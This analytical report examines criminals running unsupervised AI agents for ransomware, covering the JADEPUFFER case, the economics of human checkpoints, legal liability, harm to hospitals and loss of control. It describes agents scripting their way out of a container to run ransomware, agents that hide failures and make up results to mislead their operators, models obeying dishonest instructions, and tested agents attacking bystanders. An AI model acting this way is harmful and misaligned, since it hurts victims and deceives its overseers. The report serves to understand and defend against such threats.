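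The security firm ZeroFox (2026) expects more failures of this kind. It considers the code that autonomous agents currently write unreliable and likely to lead to broken extortion demands.

### Was there a victim?

Clark's account strongly suggests that the first server was a decoy, although he never calls it one. Security researchers often leave such a machine, known as a honeypot, open on purpose so that they can record whoever breaks in. Clark writes that one stolen file landed "inside the jail" and that the system logged it as "a captured artifact". He also calls the text the agent read "planted". The same server was still open in July, although his first report had advised everyone to close that hole and a customer would probably have done so.

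If so, the keys and passwords that the agent collected there were probably bait, and nobody lost anything of value on that machine.

The database server looks more like a real victim's. Clark calls it a production server and redacts its database names, which he would have little reason to do for a honeypot. But Sysdig was watching from the first machine, through which the agent sent its code, so it could see the commands and some of the replies but couldn't inspect the damage on the database server itself. Clark also writes that "the target" presented the planted text, and he uses "target" for both machines, so his report leaves a small possibility that the database server was a decoy too. CyberScoop says that Sysdig didn't name the victim, and none of these accounts quotes the server's owner.

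The public record therefore contains evidence of only one probable victim. Clark told CyberScoop that his team had not seen operations against any others. A decoy server is nearly as good as a real company's server for studying how an agent behaves when nobody corrects it, and it probably produces a better recording. It is a poor test of how well agents can get past defences, since it is designed to be broken into. The database server wasn't much of a test either. Clark describes the infrastructure as neglected and says none of the techniques were new or sophisticated.

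### ENCFORGE

By mid-July the operator was back on the first server with a better tool, a ready-made ransomware program called ENCFORGE. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, reports that the program looks for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models and their training data. Clark estimates that rebuilding one production model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. He identifies the operator mainly by the email address in the ransom note, which anyone could have copied from his first report. But the intruder also returned to a server that Sysdig had not publicly identified, which a copycat would have had more trouble finding.

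The agent had to improvise again because it failed to download ENCFORGE and was confined to a container, a walled-off part of the machine. In under six minutes, it wrote and revised a series of scripts meant to carry the program out of the container and run it on the machine itself. The last script did a trial scan, started the real encryption and then counted the encrypted files.

Clark doesn't report that count or explain how the agent could copy out a program that had failed to download. Later accounts are more definite than his. Campus Technology reports that the agent eventually ran the ransomware on the machine. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classes the harm as "realized, not hypothetical", which Clark's report doesn't establish. If the server was a decoy, any models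 on it were probably worthless.

As designed, the new program fixed most of the June errors. It encrypts files with a new key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can reverse this, and the operator presumably has it, so recovery no longer depends on an agent saving a key. The program encrypts files, whereas the June agent had deleted databases, and it can resume after an interruption without corrupting files it has already processed. The note tells victims to write for payment instructions instead of giving a Bitcoin address. It also doesn't claim that data was stolen, and Clark found that the program had no means of sending any.

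Although Clark describes ENCFORGE as ransomware "built to destroy AI models", its victims would have a better chance of recovery than the owner of the June database. Recovery would depend on the operator having kept the private key and being willing to use it, and no account describes a victim getting anything back.

It is harder to say whether the operator learned from his mistakes. Shane Barney of Keeper Security, quoted in *Security Experts Discuss the Evolution of JADEPUFFER* (Alger, 2026), assumes that he built ENCFORGE between the two campaigns. Clark says only that the change is consistent with such an investment. The campaigns were at most a few weeks apart, and the operator could have bought ENCFORGE or already had it. He could also have read about the lost key in Sysdig's public report.

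In June the agent wrote the encryption code itself and mishandled the key, which left the operator no chance of being paid. In July the agent improvised the delivery, but the operator planned to use fixed software for the encryption. He does not seem to have added a checkpoint. The trial scan would have been a natural place for one, since it lists what the program is about to lock, but the agent's script started the real run without waiting for an answer.

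## Why would a criminal remove the human checkpoints?

Removing the checkpoints lets an operator attack more victims in less time and with less work, and it may make him harder to trace. He also gives up the chance to catch mistakes, some of which lose him the ransom. Hardly any operators have explained their choice in public, so their motives must mostly be inferred from what they stood to gain.

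### Speed and labour

Reviewing an agent's work doesn't take long, as GTG-1002's quick approvals showed, but the agent can wait hours when nobody is there to answer. If it asks for approval at one in the morning, it may not get it until nine, and by then the victim's security team may have found and stopped the intrusion.

Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, relays an FBI warning that some attackers using Artex gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it. Waiting overnight for a sleeping operator to approve a step would more than triple that time, though the figure doesn't show that those attackers had removed their checkpoints. Speed can also make up for the conspicuous traces that these tools leave, since a thief may only need to take something valuable before anyone stops him. Speed matters much less after the ransom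 note is sent, because the victim will probably take days to answer anyway, so a checkpoint at that stage would barely delay the operator.

The saving in labour is easier to estimate. Over a few weeks from 25 September 2026, one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker did no further work after launching the agents. The models cost about $5,000 to run, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. Forlini doesn't say what the hacker earned. If reviewing one target took $200 worth of his time, reviewing all 1,200 would have cost $240,000. Reviewing only the 100 or so successful breaches would have cost about $20,000, four times as much as the models.

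Skilled people are scarce as well as expensive. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, which is mainly about states, cites research showing that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the first technical resources ran out. Agents would ease that shortage, and a criminal working alone has even fewer people to call on than an intelligence service.

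According to the summary of Forlini's article, hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters". That description fits the Artex operators who checked on their agents and occasionally changed priorities. It fits the hacker in Forlini's main example less well, because that hacker left the agents unattended. An operator can save most of the labour with or without occasional checks, since one person can check on dozens of agents as long as none of them has to wait for an answer.

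### Operators who can't judge the work

A checkpoint catches a mistake only if the person reviewing the work can recognise one. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers*, a summary of the security firm's 2026 report, describes how AI lets less skilled criminals carry out sophisticated attacks. One of its examples is The Gentlemen, a ransomware-as-a-service group that used AI to help build its management tool in three days. A member who presumably thought some of the others didn't understand the work warned them that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

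Someone who can't read a command can either approve it or ask the agent whether it is safe, which amounts to letting the agent approve its own work. He therefore loses little protection by switching off the approval prompts. But he is also the operator most likely to have set the agent up badly.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Aaron Walton's guess that an amateur was behind JADEPUFFER is about the strongest support in the public cases, and experienced operators have removed checkpoints too.

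### The risk of being traced

Investigators often identify hackers through their habits and mistakes, such as the hours they work, the language they type in, or the one time they forget to hide their home connection. An operator who logs in once to set a goal leaves fewer of these clues. Agents can also set up the servers, as GTG-20006's did, so the operator has less contact with the machines that investigators will examine. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists obscuring harmful acts among the uses criminals might have for agents. It adds that cryptocurrency payments go to addresses rather than named people and are generally irreversible.

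None of the documented cases shows an operator giving up checkpoints for this reason, though, and agents create evidence of their own. A human accomplice can memorize his instructions, but an agent's are written down, usually next to a log of everything it did, and the provider may have a copy. Researchers have already read such records from the Artex and Thai finance ministry attacks.

### What a check is worth

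An operator might drop a human check if it costs him more than it saves. Suppose a check takes $200 worth of his time, and skipping it carries a 2% chance of an error that would cost him $5,000. Even if the check catches every such error, it saves him an average of only $100 (2% of $5,000), so he would drop it.

The same error costs the victim $500,000. At a 2% chance of error, the victim's expected loss is $10,000, fifty times the price of the check that would have prevented it. The operator ignores this cost, which economists call an externality, because he doesn't pay it. Lawful businesses impose externalities too, but their victims can sue them and their insurers may insist on checks.

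More generally, a check pays for itself when

*chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of the error to the operator*

comes to more than the cost of the check. An unskilled operator who notices one error in four saves only $25 for his $200. For a skilled one who catches everything, the check breaks even when the error costs him $10,000 instead of $5,000, or when it is twice as likely.

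The argument fails when the error destroys the chance of payment. If the ransom is $200,000 and one victim in four pays, each attack is worth $50,000 on average. A 2% chance of an error that makes payment pointless, as JADEPUFFER's lost key probably did, then costs the operator an average of $1,000 per attack. That is five times the price of the check, so even an operator who cares only about money should keep it.

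The criminal may not need to keep the checkpoint for every victim, however. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that fails to save the key for one victim will probably fail with the next one too. A single test before the campaign could find that fault and protect every later ransom, after which the operator could leave the agent alone. The test would do little to protect a charity whose computer is on a victim's network, because that problem differs from one network to the next. A careful criminal could therefore fix the errors that cost him money and leave most of the ones that hurt other people.

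The operator also has to guess the 2%. If he relies on the agent's own reports of its progress, he will probably guess too low. Working at scale makes him even more careless, because when another breach costs about $50, or less with cheap stolen access to a model, ruining one victim's data is a small loss to him.

### Reasons to keep a checkpoint

Many ransomware victims hire negotiators, who may know from earlier cases whether a group restores data after payment. An established group therefore risks future income each time it doesn't restore data. In December 2022 an affiliate of LockBit attacked Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, and LockBit apologised, released a free decryption tool and said it had expelled the affiliate. Whatever part conscience played, someone had decided that the attack was bad for business. An operator with a throwaway email address has no reputation to protect,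 so he has one less reason to check what his agents do.

Police attention can matter more than reputation. In May 2021, an attack with ransomware from a group called DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major US fuel pipeline. Within days DarkSide promised to add a checkpoint by vetting every company its affiliates wanted to encrypt. Later that week the group said it was closing, and in June American investigators recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom.

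In the invented example, the risk of arrest could easily change whether the check is worth keeping. Suppose the error raises the operator's chance of going to prison by one percentage point, and he would pay $500,000 to stay out. The error then costs him another $5,000, which is just enough for the check to break even. If he believes his own government will never arrest or extradite him, that extra cost falls to nearly nothing, and he is again better off without the check.

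The criminal also may not be able to trust the agent's reports. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or mismatched information sources. The agents typically hid their failures by guessing results, switching sources without saying so, or making up files. Changing the instructions to discourage this helped only a little. Newer models may do better, but in 2026 the agents in the Artex cryptocurrency campaign still mistook successful requests for successful thefts.

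Distrust of the agent is a weak reason to keep a checkpoint, because the usual checkpoint is to read the agent's own summary. To check the work properly, the operator has to open the stolen files or try the passwords, which takes longer. An operator short of time might sensibly check only what is easy to verify, such as whether any money has arrived. This may be part of why operators have generally kept control of the money but left the technical steps to the agent.

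### Are people less honest when a machine does the work?

Handing a crime to a machine might also make it feel less like the criminal's own act. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, people who feel less responsible for an outcome are often more willing to tolerate harm, and AI users may excuse a bad result by saying "the system decided".

The main experimental evidence on dishonesty is a set of studies published in *Nature*. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed American adults ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. In the first study, which had 597 participants, 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to give the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

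| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The last figure is based on a slightly harsh definition of cheating, which included any setting short of full accuracy. But the most extreme form of cheating, reporting a six every time, also became more common when people could choose example data or set a goal. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* attributes the effect to "moral wiggle room", because a person who asks for profit never has to spell out the lie.

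People who delegated took advantage of the moral cover it gave them, but they don't seem to have delegated in order to get it. In the second study, participants could choose whether to use the program. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more of them would do so when the instructions could stay vague, but about half delegated whichever method of instruction they were offered.

Criminals usually instruct agents in ordinary language, so the third study is closer to their situation than one that uses a dial. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a language model. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as requesting some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Some only hinted at it. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the AI to do the right thing, but added that "if I could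 earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

The humans and machines differed much more in how often they followed those instructions. Across this study and a fourth one about taxes, people carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the four language models carried out about 60–95%. Those models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones vary widely. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. However, that experiment tested how agents behave alongside other agents, not whether they obey a dishonest human.

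In the tax study, the same team tried to repeat the result in a more realistic setting. Participants earned money and had to declare it, with 35% of the declared income going to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their earnings and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. One participant wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income," according to Scientific American. No independent team seems to have published a replication yet.

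Other experiments have had mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that groups trying to avoid a shared loss cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. That experiment tested generosity more than honesty, so it doesn't contradict the *Nature* result, but it does make it hard to claim that people generally behave worse when they delegate to machines. The same article cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another human, and dishonest people preferred machines.

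These findings are weak evidence about career criminals, because the participants were ordinary adults playing for at most 60 cents, and nearly all of them were honest when they acted on their own. The effect depends on people feeling less guilty about cheating when they only give a vague instruction. Someone who already extorts companies for a living has presumably found another way to deal with guilt. Moral distance might matter more for a newcomer, or for an experienced criminal who would hesitate to lock a hospital's files himself, but nobody has tested either.

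The results on obedience are probably more relevant. An operator who replaces human accomplices with agents no longer has to worry that an accomplice will refuse an order, demand a bigger share or talk to the police. Professional accomplices aren't typical adults either, so we can't infer from the 25–40% figure how often they refuse.

### Does autonomy reduce criminal liability?

Letting an agent run alone gives an operator little legal protection if he told it to commit a crime. He has a better argument if the agent did something he never asked for. His liability depends on what he intended and which risks he knew about, and the rules on both differ somewhat between the United States and England.

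*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes an existing distinction between crimes *with* AI, where a person uses it as a tool, and crimes *by* AI, where the system's autonomy raises questions about who is liable. Extortion by an unattended agent is mostly a crime with AI, though it looks like a crime by AI, because a person chose the crime, started it and hoped to collect the money. Neither country's law treats the agent as a person who could take the blame instead.

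American courts have faced a similar problem before. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that spread much faster than he had planned and crashed thousands of computers. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause the damage. A federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that proving he intended the unauthorised access was enough.

Congress has since rewritten that law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and it now grades damage by the offender's state of mind. Someone who sends a program or command and intentionally causes damage can get up to ten years in prison for a first offence. If he intentionally breaks in and recklessly causes damage, meaning he knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, the maximum is generally five years. If he intentionally breaks in and causes damage and loss without being reckless, the maximum is one year. So an operator who only wanted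 to steal data may still be guilty if his agent unexpectedly deletes it.

In England and Wales, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly do something unauthorised to a computer, either intending to impair the computer or its data or being reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The Act suits AI agents well because doing an act includes causing it to be done, and the intention or recklessness need not relate to any particular computer.

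The unattended agent also encrypted the computer of the charity upstairs from the furniture wholesaler. The operator had never heard of the charity, but that hardly helps him under the English Act, because he meant to encrypt other people's computers and didn't need to have this one in mind. An American prosecutor could make much the same argument, since the most serious of the three offences requires intentional damage to "a protected computer", not to a particular one the defendant had chosen.

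A naive operator might have a better defence in England than in the United States when his agent causes a kind of damage he didn't intend. The House of Lords held in *R v G* (2003) that a person is reckless only if he was aware of the risk and it was unreasonable to take it. Someone who honestly never thought that his data-stealing agent might delete anything could escape the English damage offence, though he would still be guilty of the break-in. In the United States he would still face the one-year offence. But it would be hard to believe that he never thought of the risk if he had switched off a setting that asks for approval before dangerous commands, because switching it off can itself be evidence that he knew.

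The United States and England both impose heavier sentences for some harms that go far beyond what the criminal planned. An American offender who intentionally damages a computer and recklessly causes a death, for example by disabling a hospital's systems, can get life in prison. England has a separate offence for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the economy, the environment or national security. The offender must also have intended that damage or been reckless about it, and the maximum sentence in the gravest cases is life.

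The hardest cases start with a vague goal. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase his cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. If the agent broke into someone's wallet instead, prosecutors in either country would have trouble showing that the operator intended or knew about the unauthorised access. Courts can sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact as if he knew it. That principle might apply to an operator who kept his instructions vague on purpose, but its use in cases involving AI agents is largely untested.

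The security consultant Joseph Steinberg told Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, that if an AI "goes out and hacks", its owners should be criminally responsible. Lake's article was about agents that misbehaved while companies or researchers were using and testing them. Those owners hadn't set out to attack anyone, so holding them criminally liable would usually take more than proof of ownership. A criminal who launches an extortion agent already intends to commit a crime.

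American courts can also punish the operator for some of the harm he left out of his calculation. For computer crimes, the federal sentencing guidelines have long counted a victim's repair costs and revenue lost to the interruption, even if the offender could not have foreseen them. Much of the $500,000 could therefore lengthen his sentence. The threat of a longer sentence will affect his decision about the $200 check only if he thinks there is a real chance of being caught.

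## Who else gets hurt when nobody is checking?

An unsupervised agent can hurt people its operator never meant to harm. It might destroy data by mistake, attack whoever is easiest to reach, or move from a supplier to its customers, and no person is watching who might decide to spare a hospital. But attacks caused harm on this scale before AI agents existed, and there is little evidence that human criminals show mercy before the damage is done.

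Collateral damage includes both harm to people or systems the operator didn't aim at and harm to the target that brings him no gain.

### The damage worms did without AI

The WannaCry worm struck on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, notes that the National Health Service (NHS) "was not the specific target". The worm still locked 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, out of some of their devices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send patients elsewhere. The worm could have locked many more machines if a security researcher had not activated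 its kill switch on the evening of the attack.

In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found that admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6% during the week of the attack. They valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. Deaths in emergency departments did not rise, though they call this a crude measure of harm. At least 139 people with possible cancer had urgent appointments cancelled. The government estimated the cost at more than £92 million, including restoring the computers. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, so the attackers gained nothing from the disruption.

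NotPetya followed in June. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to international cyber law, reports that Russian military intelligence planted the malware in tax software that Ukrainian businesses used. It also reports that about 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, with the rest spread around the world. The White House called the attack "reckless" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

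*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces losses among the customers of eight large companies that the NotPetya malware hit directly. Two of the eight were the shipping company Maersk, which lost about $300 million, and the drug maker Merck, which lost about $670 million and couldn't fill some vaccine orders. Customers of the eight companies lost an estimated $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies did. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The study leaves out hospitals, governments, privately held companies and every firm in Ukraine or Russia, so the full cost was higher.

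An AI agent could in principle do less collateral damage than either worm, because it reads what it finds and can tell a hospital from a bank, which neither worm could do. Whether it does less damage depends on what its operator asked for and how well it interprets the network it is in.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If an agent encrypts the wrong machine, the operator can send the victim the key, provided he has one. But he can't restore data that the agent deleted without keeping a copy, and he can't take back data once it is public. A checkpoint therefore protects victims most just before the agent deletes or publishes data.

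JADEPUFFER's agent deleted databases and probably lost the only key to the records it had encrypted. NotPetya had much the same effect on purpose. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the decryption keys, because they wanted to paralyse Ukraine rather than collect money.

A human reviewer would have caught one of JADEPUFFER's errors more easily than the other. Anyone hoping for a ransom could see the problem with a list of databases to delete, but only someone who read or tested the code would have noticed that it never saved the key.

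Publishing stolen data can't be undone, and it mostly hurts people who have no part in the negotiation. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operators who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. The data included hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. These operators evidently published the data on purpose, but if an unattended agent published the wrong company's files by mistake, nobody could make them private again.

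### Victims chosen because they were reachable

Ransomware crews usually look for organisations that will pay, so somebody normally sees the victim's name. One hacker's agents tried to break into 1,200 websites at a cost of about $4 per attempt. When attempts cost so little, criminals have little reason to choose targets carefully, so the victims are whoever has a security weakness the agents can exploit.

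The operators who published the technology provider's data belong to a group that Anthropic suspects is affiliated with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to leak it. One member of the group downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and automatically searched them for login keys that developers had left inside. That search and a similar one gave him the access he used in most of his confirmed breaches. He chose the search method, but the organisations he found depended on whose developers had been careless.

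The affiliates' victims included a nonprofit, an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records, and an energy company. The operators claimed they could control the current flowing to electric-car chargers in the homes of the energy company's customers, though Anthropic doesn't report that they tampered with any. Anthropic says that operators who work this way often "may not directly understand each target environment" and leave the specifics to the AI. An operator who hadn't expected to reach home chargers would have had no reason to tell his agent to avoid them.

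This way of choosing victims is bad for public services with weak security. Before WannaCry, inspectors assessed cyber-security on site at 88 NHS trusts, and none passed, according to the National Audit Office. A criminal who attacks whatever is open will therefore hit hospitals fairly often without having anything against them.

### From one supplier to its customers

Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate seemed to specialise in breaking into suppliers to reach their customers. This operator breached a company that hosts software for other businesses and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. The stolen data included more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 corporate tenants (companies' separate areas within a shared cloud service). Anthropic says this took about 34 hours and that AI agents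 did nearly all of the work, but it isn't clear whether that time covers the whole breach or only the theft of the tokens.

Reviewing each of those 200 customers for ten minutes would have taken a person about 33 hours. An operator who wants to finish in a day or two can't spend even ten minutes on each one.

But the spread to customers was deliberate. When these criminals steal data from a software provider, they often threaten to leak its customers' data as well as its own, so a provider with more customers faces more pressure to pay. The operator targeted the customers as a group, though he probably couldn't have named most of them. The people described in the customers' records, such as employees and shoppers, are closer to bystanders.

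Close human involvement would not necessarily have reduced the damage. In another case in the same report, the attacker used Claude more as an assistant, to understand a supplier's systems and build tools for copying data. That attack reached thousands of customer organisations, far more than the attack in which agents did nearly everything. Two cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the number of victims depends more on how many customers a supplier has than on how closely anyone supervises the agent.

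Spies also harm bystanders. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, compromised at least three companies that manage hotel Wi-Fi to reach people connected with Ukraine. The group sent guests' traffic at the affected hotels to its own servers, whether or not those guests had ties to Ukraine.

The lack of an approval step matters more when the operator never planned to attack through a supplier. In one of the Artex cases, the agents reportedly found and carried out such an attack on their own. An operator who had to approve it could at least have asked who the supplier's customers were.

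Attacks can also harm organisations that the attacker never breaks into. NotPetya disabled a dictation and transcription service that the software company Nuance ran for hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* reports that an attack on one healthcare organisation coincided with disruption at nearby emergency departments. Even a conscientious reviewer would struggle to foresee this kind of harm, because a list of machines to encrypt doesn't show which hospitals depend on them.

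### Do criminals spare hospitals?

Ransomware gangs have sometimes given hospitals free decryption tools. That mercy might plausibly disappear if an agent replaces the people who made those decisions. In the best-known cases, though, the gangs relented after the attack, so any human check before the encryption had either failed or never existed.

In May 2021 the Conti gang encrypted the systems of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public healthcare. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, describes how staff across the country had to go back to pen and paper. Six days after the attack, Conti posted a working decryption key, but it still threatened to sell or publish the stolen data unless the HSE paid. The Irish government had refused to pay.

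PwC thinks it highly likely that the HSE would have lost significant amounts of data without the decryption key, because it made offline backups only periodically. Even with the key, recovery took more than four months. Conti had been inside the network for eight weeks before the encryption. In the last two days, the attacker was browsing folders and opening files, so he could easily have realised that this was a health service.

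LockBit was slower to relent after the attack on Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), taking 13 days to apologise and offer its free tool. SickKids said that by 1 January 2023 it had restored more than 60% of its priority systems and was still assessing whether to use the tool. HotHardware's *LockBit Ransomware Gang Issues Rare Apology For Attacking SickKids Hospital* reports that the tool didn't seem to work on Windows machines. LockBit already had a rule against encrypting medical institutions where people could die, as Cyber Daily reports, but a human affiliate had broken it.

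In May 2024 the Black Basta gang attacked Ascension, a large American hospital network, and leaked messages show some of the reasons it relented. SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group's Inner Workings* describes a member called "tinker" proposing to unlock the hospitals for free and demand a large ransom for the stolen data instead. He had read a post by a doctor who needed six hours to move a patient to palliative care and get a morphine prescription. He worried that a death would get the attack treated as terrorism, and said he didn't "want to go to hell" if a child died. The apparent leader, "gg", was sure that the FBI would get involved. Black Basta gave Ascension the decryption tool and showed evidence that it had deleted the data, and apparently nobody paid.

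Conscience and fear are hard to separate in those messages, and SecurityWeek warns that some may be sarcastic. But gg had a chance to show restraint much earlier. In November 2023, according to eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks*, someone offered him access to a related Catholic healthcare facility and asked whether it bothered him that it was a church. He answered "No". A criminal gang is unlikely to have a stronger human check than that question, and it didn't protect anyone.

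Many other hospitals received no such help. According to PwC, the FBI had identified at least 16 Conti attacks on American healthcare by the day Conti released the Irish key. Other hospitals hit with LockBit's ransomware still faced ransom demands, according to HotHardware. After ambulances were diverted and operations cancelled at another healthcare provider, Black Basta told the provider that this "wasn't our goal" but still insisted on payment for the data.

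A gang can also suddenly drop its limits on whom affiliates may attack. HIPAA Journal reports that after police action against the ALPHV gang in December 2023, the gang told affiliates, "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere." *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the American cyber-security agency CISA, updated in February 2024, found that healthcare then became the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims whose data the gang leaked. CISA thinks the gang's announcement was the likely reason.

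Human checkpoints may still protect some hospitals. When a criminal recognises a hospital's name and decides not to attack, there is no incident to report, so the public record misses these cases and nobody knows how common they are.

Criminals can show the kind of mercy that is on record without supervising the attack, as long as they notice the consequences afterwards and have a working key. An operator who left his agent alone for a week could still read the news and send the hospital a key. JADEPUFFER's operator probably couldn't have sent a working key in June even if he had wanted to. Unattended agents may therefore threaten this kind of mercy mainly by making irreversible mistakes, and by hitting so many victims that their operators don't follow what happens to each one.

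### Telling an agent whom to avoid

An operator could restore some restraint by writing limits into the agent's instructions. He could tell it to avoid hospitals, charities and emergency services, to stop if it finds patient records, and never to delete anything. An agent that can read files and recognise an organisation's name could often follow these instructions, whereas a worm could not follow most of them.

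Criminals already automate some rules that protect them. When ALPHV lifted its other limits, it kept the ban on attacking members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. Some gangs build a similar rule into their ransomware, which checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if it finds Russian. They presumably do this to avoid trouble with police at home rather than out of concern for the victims.

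There seems to be no public record of a criminal telling an AI agent to spare anyone. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 gave it standing instructions about which targets to prioritise, and his victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. GTG-50020 kept a file defining the scope of the work against each target. Professional security testers use such documents partly to list what they must not touch, but Anthropic doesn't mention any exclusions in GTG-50020's. The lack of a record is weak evidence that criminals don't tell agents to spare people, because few accounts reproduce what operators told their agents. The exposed Artex databases contain operators' instructions and would be a good place to look.

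Even a well-meant instruction to spare certain victims would fail to protect some of them. A rule about hospitals might not cover the company that stores their test results, and the agent might not identify a computer on a furniture wholesaler's network as belonging to the charity upstairs. The operator would also have to think of each exception beforehand, whereas a person at a checkpoint can react to something unexpected.

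### More attacks or worse ones?

Total harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the average harm per attack, and agents can raise the first while lowering the second. Suppose a criminal attacks ten companies a year and costs each $1 million. With agents, he attacks 200 smaller companies a year and costs each $100,000. The average harm falls by 90%, but the total doubles from $10 million to $20 million.

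Several sources from 2026 suggest that attacks are becoming more common:

- El Español's *Los ciberataques crecen un 24% en lo que va de año* (2026) reports in its headline that cyberattacks had risen 24% so far that year, with one in five aimed at healthcare. It says AI has sped up break-ins without changing the overall situation.
- Sandle (2026), in *Ransomware's invisible majority*, reports a 77% increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims.
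- Muncaster (2026), in *UK Healthcare Sector Records Tenfold Increase in Cyber-Attacks*, cites 264,000 events that the security firm SonicWall recorded in five months. An event in a security firm's count need not have harmed anyone.

*Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026) reports IBM's latest estimate for the sector, down from $7.42 million in 2025. A wave of small breaches would lower the average, so the drop doesn't show that attacks have become less severe. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a count that comes closer to measuring harm to patients. Researchers compiled it from news reports and announcements, and found that some incidents that delayed surgery or diverted ambulances were never reported to the federal government.

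These figures don't distinguish attacks that agents ran from attacks that people ran, so they can't show whether unattended agents affect the number of attacks, the harm each one does, or both. To separate these effects, investigators would have to compare supervised and unsupervised attacks on similar victims, and count the losses of suppliers, customers and patients as well as those of the organisation attacked.

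Individual attacks may get worse, because faster attacks leave less time to warn others. During the eight weeks that Conti spent in the HSE's network, one hospital noticed the intrusion and raised the alarm. The next day, that hospital and Ireland's Department of Health both stopped attacks on their own networks. By contrast, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. But a fast attack may miss systems that a patient intruder would find.

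There is stronger evidence that agents allow more attacks. One hacker carried out about 100 breaches at a cost of about $50 each. Even if these did less damage than a skilled human crew's breaches, few crews could have attacked so many companies for so little money.

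## Can criminals lose control of their own agents?

Criminals can probably lose control of their agents, because organisations with much better monitoring have already lost control of theirs. In July 2026, agents being tested by OpenAI and a British government institute attacked or tried to deceive people who had nothing to do with the tests. But no known criminal case includes an operator who tried and failed to stop an agent. An abandoned agent that keeps itself running for months is a more distant prospect.

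An operator has lost control of his agent when he can't reliably direct, correct or stop it, not merely when he isn't watching it. The hacker who left his agents to attack 1,200 websites could presumably have shut them down at any time. JADEPUFFER's agent made mistakes that probably ruined the ransom attempt, but there is no sign that it ignored an order. The difference between losing control and not watching matters less if the operator learns about a problem only after the damage is done.

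### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws on 130 earlier works to grade loss of control by how much harm it does and how hard the harm is to interrupt. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, distinguishes three levels:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that American agencies use for a national-level event.
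- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though not impossible.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

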